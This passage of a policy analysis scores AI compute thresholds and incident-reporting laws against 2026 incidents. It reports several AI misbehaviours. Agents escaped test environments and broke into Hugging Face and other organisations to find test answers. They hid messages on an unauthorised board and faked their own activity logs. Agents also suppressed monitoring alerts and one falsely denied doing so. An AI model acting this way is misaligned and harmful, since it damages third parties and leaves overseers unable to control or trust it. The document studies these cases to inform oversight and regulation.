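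An Australian government health portal that holds Medicare data was breached in June. Information Age reported in November that the government had not learned of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports a third case, which Reuters uncovered, in which autonomous agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May.

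After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for an August hearing. A mistake in setting up the test environment had left the models connected to the internet. By September Anthropic had counted four such cases and said it had found no attempt at concealment in them.

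Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

| When | Developer | Outcome | Column | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview exploited unknown flaws in controlled tests | Capability in tests | None |
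| May 2026 | OpenAI | Agents flooded RubyGems; some packages tried to steal credentials | Harm done | At least minor |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Agents hijacked a German website | Harm done | Probably moderate |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Breach of an Australian health portal | Harm done | Minor, by the prime minister's account |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face and took private data | Harm done | Moderate |
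| Disclosed July 2026 | OpenAI | Another unreleased model left its test environment and posted on GitHub | Harm narrowly avoided | None known |
| Disclosed July to September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude models entered outside organisations' systems in four cases | Harm done | At least minor |
| Disclosed August 2026 | Meta | A model entered an outside company's systems | Harm done | Unclear |
| Disclosed September 2026 | Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | Harm done | Unclear |

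The table is certainly incomplete. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched for them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July, warned that other developers might have incidents to disclose even if they had been silent, and this soon proved true of Meta and Google.

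For almost all of these entries, we don't know whether the model was above 10^26 operations, because the developers haven't published the figures. Some of the Claude models were quite possibly below that level, because Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations.

### Biological misuse and mass-casualty harm

No biological attack carried out with a frontier model's help is publicly known, but the evidence for that is thin. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes risks that had been hypothetical as now documented. Its examples are models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining access to outside databases. A biological case would have been a much stronger example, so its absence suggests that there was none to cite. But the police could have foiled a plot and kept it secret, so the entry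 should read "none known" rather than "none".

The column for capability shown in tests is not empty, since Anthropic's 2025 trial of weapons planning with Claude Opus 4 belongs there.

No one has publicly established that a frontier model materially contributed to an event on SB 53's catastrophic scale. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so if a model helped to plan a lawful military strike that killed many people, those deaths would not count, however large the model's part. The Department of Defense was using Claude in early 2026, according to LawAI's account of the department's contract dispute with Anthropic. A scorer who cares about harm whether or not the law counts it should keep a separate entry for military use.

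### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and the models were supposed to have no internet access.

Agents got onto the internet, searched for the answers to their test, and suspected that Hugging Face held them. From 10 July they used other people's credentials to get into its systems. Over the next few days they ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data, along with credentials to the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test material into a public dataset. None of this improved their scores. Most already had the answers they needed, but mistakenly believed that OpenAI's grading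 required more.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI made the connection the next day and announced it on 21 July.

The public account kept changing for weeks. OpenAI (2026) first attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

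The Assembly's background paper, quoting Politico, described the attack as 17,600 actions over four days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the main numbers from an outside review that METR and Redwood Research published in late August. The review found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, while earlier accounts had suggested only one or two agents. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. An entry written in July would have named the right companies but understated the scale of the attack.

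According to Mission Local, the outside review covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the failure. We therefore know much less about what OpenAI knew than about its models' behaviour.

On the scale above, the event was moderate. The known losses were private data, credentials and a great deal of clean-up work, and nobody was hurt. The event also belongs under harm narrowly avoided, because the agents had gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers at a company that stores models and data for much of the AI industry. They were trying to cheat on a test, and agents with a destructive aim could have done far more harm with the same access.

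### Taking the case through SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, so the date is no obstacle. Four conditions remain.

Developers must report incidents that involve one of their frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI describes the prototype as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", which doesn't help much without a training compute figure for Sol. LawAI found no public data that settles whether the prototype exceeded the threshold. Both models took part in the attack, so only one of them needs to have exceeded it, but whether either did is unknown.

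SB 53 requires "a frontier developer" to report incidents, whatever its revenue. A September 2025 committee analysis by the California State Assembly also applies this duty to any frontier model developer. The Assembly's background paper describes the law as applying to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but that limit applies only to the heavier duties. OpenAI would meet the revenue test anyway, since its revenue is far above $500 million.

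An incident report can concern an unreleased model, provided that the model has already passed 10^26 operations. Several accounts give the impression that the law covers only released models, but the reporting duty contains no such limit. The law defines "deploy" separately and uses it for other duties, such as publishing a transparency report. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use, and the incident form must record whether the event involved internal use.

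**The event.** A "critical safety incident" is any one of four things:

| What the law makes reportable | What happened in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, with known losses nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
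| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Hidden messages and falsified records, during a test of hacking ability | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". KQED gives two reasons: the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also says the reporting duty applies only to incidents outside an evaluation.

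The only sound reason is the lack of injury or catastrophic harm, which rules out everything in the table except deception. The exclusion for evaluations appears only in the provision on deception, and it is narrower than the press accounts suggest. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well models exploit software, and KQED itself reports that the models were told to hack but not to leave the test environment.

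That leaves deception as the only remaining possibility. According to Mission Local, the outside review found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique used against the developer's monitoring. It is much harder to say whether this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI thinks no developer can judge this with confidence, and the statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world would support a finding that the risk had risen. Snow gave his answer sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their full reports, so he may not have had the evidence of faked logs. A different official could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion on deception, though it would still have been unclear whether the compute threshold was met.

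The state's later actions also suggest that the definition was the problem. Governor Newsom ordered his Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law and, according to LawAI, specifically asked for a definition that covers this kind of loss of control. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and recommended wider incident reporting.

The gap is partly the result of a late amendment. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the bill, the amendment added the words about death or bodily injury to the definition. If the legislature had not attached that condition to loss of control, the July attack would have been reportable as long as the model met the compute threshold.

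In this instance the state lost little time because of the gap, since the 15-day limit would have run out in early August and OpenAI had announced its part on 21 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Under a broader duty to report near misses within 15 days, the state could have learned of this by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But someone would have had to recognise what the behaviour meant, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not.

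Even a valid report might have given the state very little information. SB 53 requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the event involved internal use. Ziosi describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. Here the evidence came from the victim, from OpenAI's disclosures and from reviewers whom OpenAI chose to admit.

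### The same event under the EU's AI Act

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which makes the AI Act look more effective than SB 53, but LawAI argues that the Act deserves only part of the credit.

The Act's definition of a serious incident was also a poor fit. The only listed harm that might apply is serious harm to property, and lawyers generally take "property" here to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither document binds a court. LawAI finds their reading persuasive because a reporting duty for AI models that left out most cyberattacks would defeat its purpose.

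The Act also might not have covered the prototype, because it mainly applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI never put this one there. The incident could still fall under the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved too, and an incident is reportable if a covered model contributed to it, even indirectly. OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, a day or two before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

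OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. The record should therefore list separately whether the rule required a report and whether the developer made one. For Hugging Face, the rule probably required a report, and the developer made one.

The release date also matters for lead time. Measured from Sol's release, the Act's lead time before the harm was at most two days. The prototype has no release date, so a rule that applied only from release would have given no warning.

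### Whether SB 1047 would have done better

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because there were several ways to trigger the bill. The bill's text largely supports his claim about the incident.

SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, meaning the mass casualties or very costly attacks that the bill aimed to prevent. The increase could come from a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested or from a critical failure of technical controls, and both happened in July. The definition did not require death or injury, and developers would have had 72 hours to report to the attorney general. OpenAI could still have disputed that the attack increased the risk of a critical harm, but that test is easier to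 meet than SB 53's, which also requires deception.

Wiener's claim is weaker where it concerns the model, because SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53 and also a cost test. If the prototype and Sol were both below 10^26, neither law would have covered them.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. It banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk but exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so OpenAI could still have run the test. The bill's other requirements, including yearly outside audits, would still have applied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argues that the audits and the duty to take precautions could have helped prevent losses of control like this one. They might have, but an auditor would have had to notice a weakness whose importance OpenAI's own security staff had missed.

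Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which its drafters had designed to be updated as threats changed. The July attack doesn't support the concern in his veto message about smaller, specialised models, since the models responsible were among OpenAI's most capable. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged a veto, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna would prefer a federal regulator.

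### OpenAI's request to amend the law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and improve their security throughout development. Constantin quotes OpenAI's definition of a serious incident, which covers anything a model does that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data.

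The word "could" is an improvement because nobody has to be injured before the definition applies. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack and probably fits the RubyGems packages that tried to steal credentials. But it appears to leave out anything a model does only to its own developer. In October OpenAI reported that agents in ordinary internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable its monitoring, and ABC News reported that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI's definition would not apply because no third party lost anything. Yet this happened outside any test, and it is closer than the Hugging Face attack to the deception that SB 53 already makes reportable.

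*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports another objection, which is that smaller competitors might not be able to absorb the costs that OpenAI can. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A company can want a rule both because it is sensible and because it hurts rivals, so OpenAI's motive doesn't settle whether the amendment is good.

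KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves. The three legislators, whose states all have SB 53-style laws, made the request without waiting for amendments.

### Lawsuits that need no threshold

State attorneys general turned to older laws. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The Alabama Attorney General's Office then announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania office states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, and the Alabama office says it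 "unleashed" one. Anyone compiling a record from these documents should take care not to list the prototype as a public product, because OpenAI never released it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also accuses it of deceiving the public about its safety. He wants a court to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from them. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, adds that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it has published and the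 safeguards it has strengthened since July.

Neither of those claims depends on how many operations OpenAI used to train a model, or on whether anybody was injured. The theory is untested for AI agents, though, and the state filed its suit almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. LawAI thinks prosecutors also have a plausible argument under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law, but a court would first have to decide whose intent counts when nobody told the agents to break in. If California's case goes ahead, the state can seek internal documents that the outside reviewers never examined. These could show how OpenAI interpreted the warning signs in May, and perhaps how much compute it used to train the prototype.

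## Scoring each threshold for hits, misses and false alarms

A threshold divides models into those it covers and those it doesn't. Later evidence divides the same models into dangerous and harmless ones, and comparing the two divisions gives the score.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Not covered** | Miss | Correct pass |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous models that the threshold covered: hits ÷ (hits + misses). Precision is the share of covered models that were dangerous: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). Either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A threshold of one operation would cover every dangerous model, but also every harmless one. A threshold just below the largest dangerous model would cover very few harmless models but miss most of the dangerous ones. Lead time also matters, because covering a model after it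 has caused harm is of little use.

### Which models count as dangerous

The test for danger can't depend on compute, or the score would be circular. Here a model counts as dangerous if its developer declared that it had reached a company threshold for severe misuse, or could not rule this out. It also counts if tests showed that it could enable severe misuse, or if it did at least moderate harm. A model counts as not dangerous only if its developer tested for this ability and ruled it out. All other models are left unscored, even if they seem harmless.

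Eight named models count as dangerous under this rule. They include GPT-5, because OpenAI treats its GPT-5 family as High in biology. The latest is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

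The harmless models all come from Anthropic, which ruled out that any model before Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biology threshold and kept Claude Sonnet 4 in its lower tier. Some of Anthropic's early tests were weak, so even these verdicts could be wrong. Epoch AI made the compute estimates, and all of those for Claude models are low-precision or speculative.

| Model | Evidence of danger | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
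|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Ruled out | Probably (1.6 × 10^25) | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ruled out | Probably (3.6 × 10^25) | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ruled out | Probably (3.4 × 10^25) | Probably not |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ruled out | Probably (5.0 × 10^25) | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | Not ruled out, biology | Probably (1.5 × 10^26) | Uncertain |
| GPT-5 | High, biology | Probably | Uncertain |
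| ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, biology and cybersecurity | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Exploited unknown flaws in tests | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face attack | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's prototype | Hugging Face attack | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
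| Grok-3 and Grok 4 | Not established | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 | Not established | No | No |

### Scoring the two compute lines

The 10^25 line has two probable hits (Opus 4 and GPT-5), four probable false alarms and no established miss. On those models its catch rate is 2 out of 2 and its precision is 2 out of 6, or 33 percent.

Six dangerous models have undisclosed compute. If all six were above the 10^25 threshold, the catch rate would be 8 out of 8 and precision would be 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. If all six were below it, the catch rate would fall to 2 out of 8. Most or all of them were probably above it, because OpenAI had probably passed 10^25 with GPT-4 in 2023 and Anthropic with Claude 3 Opus in 2024, and both companies have far more chips now.

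Nobody outside the companies can confirm a single hit for the 10^26 threshold. The models that clearly crossed it are Grok-3 and Grok 4, which have not been shown to be dangerous. The compute used for every model named as dangerous is uncertain or undisclosed.

But the threshold very probably has misses. Anthropic says it can no longer argue strongly that its models pose a low biological risk, and most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. At least one of those was almost certainly dangerous by the rule above, though outsiders can't tell which.

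### How much one model matters

The five Claude models with estimates make a useful small sample, because one company judged them all against the same kind of biological threshold. At Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, Opus 4 is the only one above 10^26 and also the only dangerous one. But that estimate is speculative. Suppose the true figure is 9 × 10^25, which is within Epoch's range:

| Line | Opus 4 at | Catch rate | Precision |
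|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 0 of 1 | Undefined, no models covered |
| 10^25 | Either figure | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

One revision, well within the stated uncertainty, turns a perfect threshold into a useless one.

The verdicts on danger could change as well. A criminal used Claude Code for extortion in 2025. If it was running Sonnet 4, that model would move from false alarm to hit, and the 10^25 line's precision on the full table would rise from 2 out of 6 to 3 out of 6. If better trials instead showed that Opus 4 and GPT-5 could not have helped a novice build a weapon, the precision would drop to zero.

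Counts this small leave the catch rate very uncertain. A catch rate of 2 out of 2 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 16 to 100 percent, and even 8 out of 8 would be consistent with a true rate as low as 63 percent. These intervals are also calculated as if the models were independent cases, although several share a developer and perhaps a base model. Epoch counts variants of one base model as a single entry, so a scorer who did the same might have fewer than eight dangerous models.

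### Scoring OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

The test of whether a model was dangerous has to be separate from the company's own declaration that the model crossed a threshold. If OpenAI's declarations settled both questions, the scorer could never record a miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI only 25 percent for outside validation of its risk models, because an internal advisory group approves them and no third party checks them. The scorer therefore has to judge danger by what the models did.

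OpenAI's classifications are easy to date. OpenAI judged in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* that GPT‑5.2‑Codex did not reach High in cybersecurity. It treated the next version as High in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It released Astra as Critical 27 days later, with stronger protections.

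GPT-5.2-Codex provisionally counts as a correct pass. GPT-5.3-Codex remains unresolved because no incident has been publicly attributed to it and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it met the High threshold.

The two models known to have attacked Hugging Face are harder to score. OpenAI presumably treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, as it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier, which would make Sol a hit. The prototype's classification is unknown. But if "covered" means that the safeguards were working when the harm occurred, the catch rate is 0 out of 2. OpenAI had switched them off for a test. Its framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, a level OpenAI first raised for Astra four weeks after the attack began. The threshold seems to have identified the right kind of danger but required safeguards at the wrong stage.

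### Lead times

| Threshold | First crossing | First related harm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, March 2023 | Extortion with Claude Code, reported August 2025 | At most 29 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok-3, released February 2025 | None tied to a model known to be above the line | Cannot be filled |
| OpenAI's High, cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Agents flooded RubyGems, May 2026 | About three months |

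The 29-month figure overstates how much warning the EU gave. The EU's duties for such models began on 2 August 2025, the same month Anthropic reported the extortion, so the law itself gave no warning. OpenAI's three-month figure is more useful, although the company has not said whether the agents in the RubyGems incident ran on a model it had classified as High.

### Rare harm makes a good filter look bad

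A filter's precision, the share of the models it covers that are dangerous, depends on how common dangerous models are as well as on how good the filter is. If ten of 1,010 models are dangerous, a very good filter might cover nine of them and only 5 percent, or 50, of the 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 9 out of 59, or 15 percent. If there were 100 dangerous models and the same 1,000 harmless ones, the same filter would have a precision of 90 out of 140, or 64 percent.

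Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. A law that covered no models at all would be right about 1,000 of the 1,010.

Kumar and Manning warn that regulators could struggle to keep up as more models cross a fixed threshold. Precision, the share of flagged models that are dangerous, will also fall unless the number of dangerous models grows as quickly, even if the rule and the regulator stay the same.

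### Companies decide what the scorer sees

Most verdicts on whether a model is dangerous come from Anthropic and OpenAI, because they test their models and publish the results. A developer that never tests for weapons knowledge has no results to report, so its models go unscored, and a careless reader may assume they are harmless.

EU law offers two ways to fill some of the gaps. Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A complete list would show which models the Act covers without revealing their compute, though it could also include models the Commission had designated below 10^25. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand documents and obtain access to models for evaluation (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so it could test models whose developers publish nothing. Neither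 the list nor these powers would settle which models are above 10^26.

### Successful safeguards look like false alarms

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI, sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Polls by Epoch and Ipsos in June and September 2026, summarised in Epoch's *Data Insights*, also found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.

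The poll results are weak evidence of a false alarm, because the polls asked individuals and were only three months apart, while the attacks Anthropic feared would fall mainly on organisations. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity software flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI were both using their models to harden software before attackers had similar ones. If a defender fixes a flaw that a model could have exploited, the danger was real even though the harm never appears. Some of the published flaws would have been found anyway, so the count doesn't measure how much harm this work prevented. But Mythos Preview had demonstrated the ability in tests, which is enough to score a hit for any threshold that covered that ability.

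### A filter is not a ban

With two hits and four false alarms, the 10^25 threshold is worthwhile if the benefit of examining a dangerous model is more than twice the waste of examining a harmless one. A registration form should easily meet that condition, since its only real downside, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), is some unintended paperwork. If crossing the threshold had meant a ban on release, Anthropic would have been unable to release four apparently harmless models, and the same score would look terrible.

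Heim and Koessler also want compute thresholds to make companies invest in understanding the risks, but the table can't show whether companies did. A model that crosses the threshold and then gets no serious testing still counts as a hit.

### Newsom's prediction about smaller models

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialized models may become "equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

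He was right about size, if "smaller" means below the bill's line of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's disclosure shows that models at or below that line helped advance the frontier in 2026. He was mostly wrong about specialisation. The Claude models are general-purpose products of one of the richest developers, and the models in the worst documented incident were among OpenAI's most capable. The best example for his view is GPT-5.3-Codex, which was built for programming and was OpenAI's first model at the High level in cybersecurity. But even that model was hardly narrow, since OpenAI says it also has the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2.

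Newsom criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A rule based on those criteria would have done worse than the bill in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. One of the models was never meant for release, so a rule based on deployment would probably have missed it.

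A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which he had requested and which came out between the two decisions, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to make them easy to revise. His defenders can fairly say that a cruder threshold is acceptable in SB 53 because it imposes lighter duties.

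They can also point out that he said "may" and gave no date. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones in cyber capability by only six to seven months. If that gap holds, abilities like those of Mythos Preview will soon be available to people who can't afford to train a frontier model, and some of them will build the specialised models he had in mind.

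### Hooker's prediction that the thresholds would fail

Hooker's (2024) predictions in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* are easier to score. She expected dangerous models to fall below fixed compute thresholds as smaller models improved. She also warned that a threshold set too high would become "decorative rather than a meaningful indicator of risk".

Her original evidence did not fully support her conclusion. She showed small models beating much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B beating Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beating BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. None of these models is on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The comparisons show that size is a poor guide to quality, but not that a model below a legal threshold could match one above it.

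She had argued that gains from better data, later training stages and computation at the time of use would not appear in a count of training operations, and such gains did arrive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a $20 million model with $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5, which had $200 million of pretraining. Extra computation on each answer can also make up for less training, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that this has limits, since most of the computation might be wasted if a GPT-4-level model were given 100,000 times the usual amount.

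She was largely right about the 10^26 line. No model known to be above it came out while Biden's order was in force, and under SB 53 it excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models. "Decorative" is close to accurate but a little harsh, because a company that trains even one model above the line becomes a frontier developer.

The evidence so far is against her on the 10^25 line, because no dangerous model is known to have fallen below it. The failures of 2026 had more to do with how laws defined an incident and when safeguards had to be in place. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from the company whose research lab she led, predicted that developers would game the thresholds and that regulators would scrutinise models that were no riskier than the rest. The four false alarms support the second prediction. No case of gaming has been established, and the companies had commercial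 reasons to train smaller models anyway.

Hooker can still make a strong case that a dangerous model below the threshold could go unnoticed, because developers and regulators look hardest at the models above it. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are unscored, so they can't be counted as safe. An independent test of capable models below 10^25 FLOP would show whether she was wrong or just early.

She was also unimpressed by the 10^23 threshold for biological models, because she saw no clearly different risk in the models that had already exceeded it. Her view is consistent with the absence of known harm, but here too there has been little public testing.

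### The supporters' prediction about the largest models

The month after Newsom's veto, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that new risks "will likely first appear in models using unprecedented amounts of computing power". It suggested setting a threshold between GPT-4's compute and what people expected GPT-5 to use, testing every model above it, and restricting only those that failed.

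The prediction holds up fairly well within one company. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, the larger Opus 4 helped novices more than the smaller Sonnet 4 did. If outsiders' guesses about Mythos are right, Anthropic's big jump in hacking ability also came with a much larger training run.

A compute threshold fails when it is used to compare models from different companies. Grok-3 used an estimated three times as much compute as Opus 4 and came out three months earlier, but it was Opus 4 that led its developer to activate new biological safeguards. Differences in how carefully companies test may explain part of that, but they don't explain OpenAI's own record. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without treating it as High in biology, then gave that rating to ChatGPT agent in July and later to GPT-5, which very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI,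 told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. A threshold set at the amount of compute GPT-5 was expected to use could have missed GPT-5.

Supporters partly anticipated this problem, acknowledging in the same article that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 might fall below a threshold. They proposed counting reinforcement learning and perhaps inference toward the threshold, or covering any model as capable as those above it. They can also argue that "largest" need not mean the biggest run, since every dangerous model on the list came from a company able to train frontier models.

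GPT-6 Astra could strengthen their case. If it used more training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch expected, OpenAI's first model at Critical may also have been its largest. A published figure for its training compute would settle this.

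## Measuring how fast a fixed compute line loses its meaning

The 10^26 threshold has not changed since October 2023, but training with 10^26 operations now produces a much better model because developers have improved their training methods and data. Each year, the threshold therefore corresponds to a more capable model, and developers can reach the capability it originally corresponded to with less and less compute.

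### The drift formula

Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. A threshold T set at time zero then corresponds, after t months, to

T × 2^(−t/h)

The result is the amount of compute that buys, at the later date, what T bought at the start.

Executive Order 14110 set its general threshold in October 2023, so by October 2026 t was 36. The best-known value of h comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who put it at about 8 months:

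10^26 × 2^(−36/8) = 10^26 × 2^(−4.5) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24

At that rate, a developer in October 2026 could use 4.4 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations and 2023 methods. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the compute would cost about $3 million instead of about $70 million. A developer that stops just below 10^26 operations today would get a model that would have taken about 2.3 × 10^27 operations in 2023.

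The 95 percent confidence interval for h runs from about 5 to 14 months. With h = 5, reaching the original capability now takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. With h = 14, it takes 1.7 × 10^25, about 25 times as many.

The EU's institutions agreed on their threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. With h = 8, the adjusted threshold for December 2026 is 4.4 × 10^23. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, at roughly 3 × 10^24, are below the legal threshold but well above the adjusted one.

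The 8-month figure covers 2012 to 2023, so applying it to the three years since the order is an extrapolation. Most newer estimates give a yearly factor g, meaning that after a year a developer needs 1/g as much compute to reach the same performance. The halving time is then 12 ÷ log2(g) months, and adjusting the threshold for three years of drift means dividing it by g³.

### Fitting curves to old models

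Ho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than 200 published results on two standard collections of text. The laws allowed loss to fall over time even when model size and the amount of training text stayed the same. The researchers calculated the halving time from the rate of that improvement.

The approach has trouble separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, because both grew together. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, calls that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. He also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

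### Retraining with old and new methods

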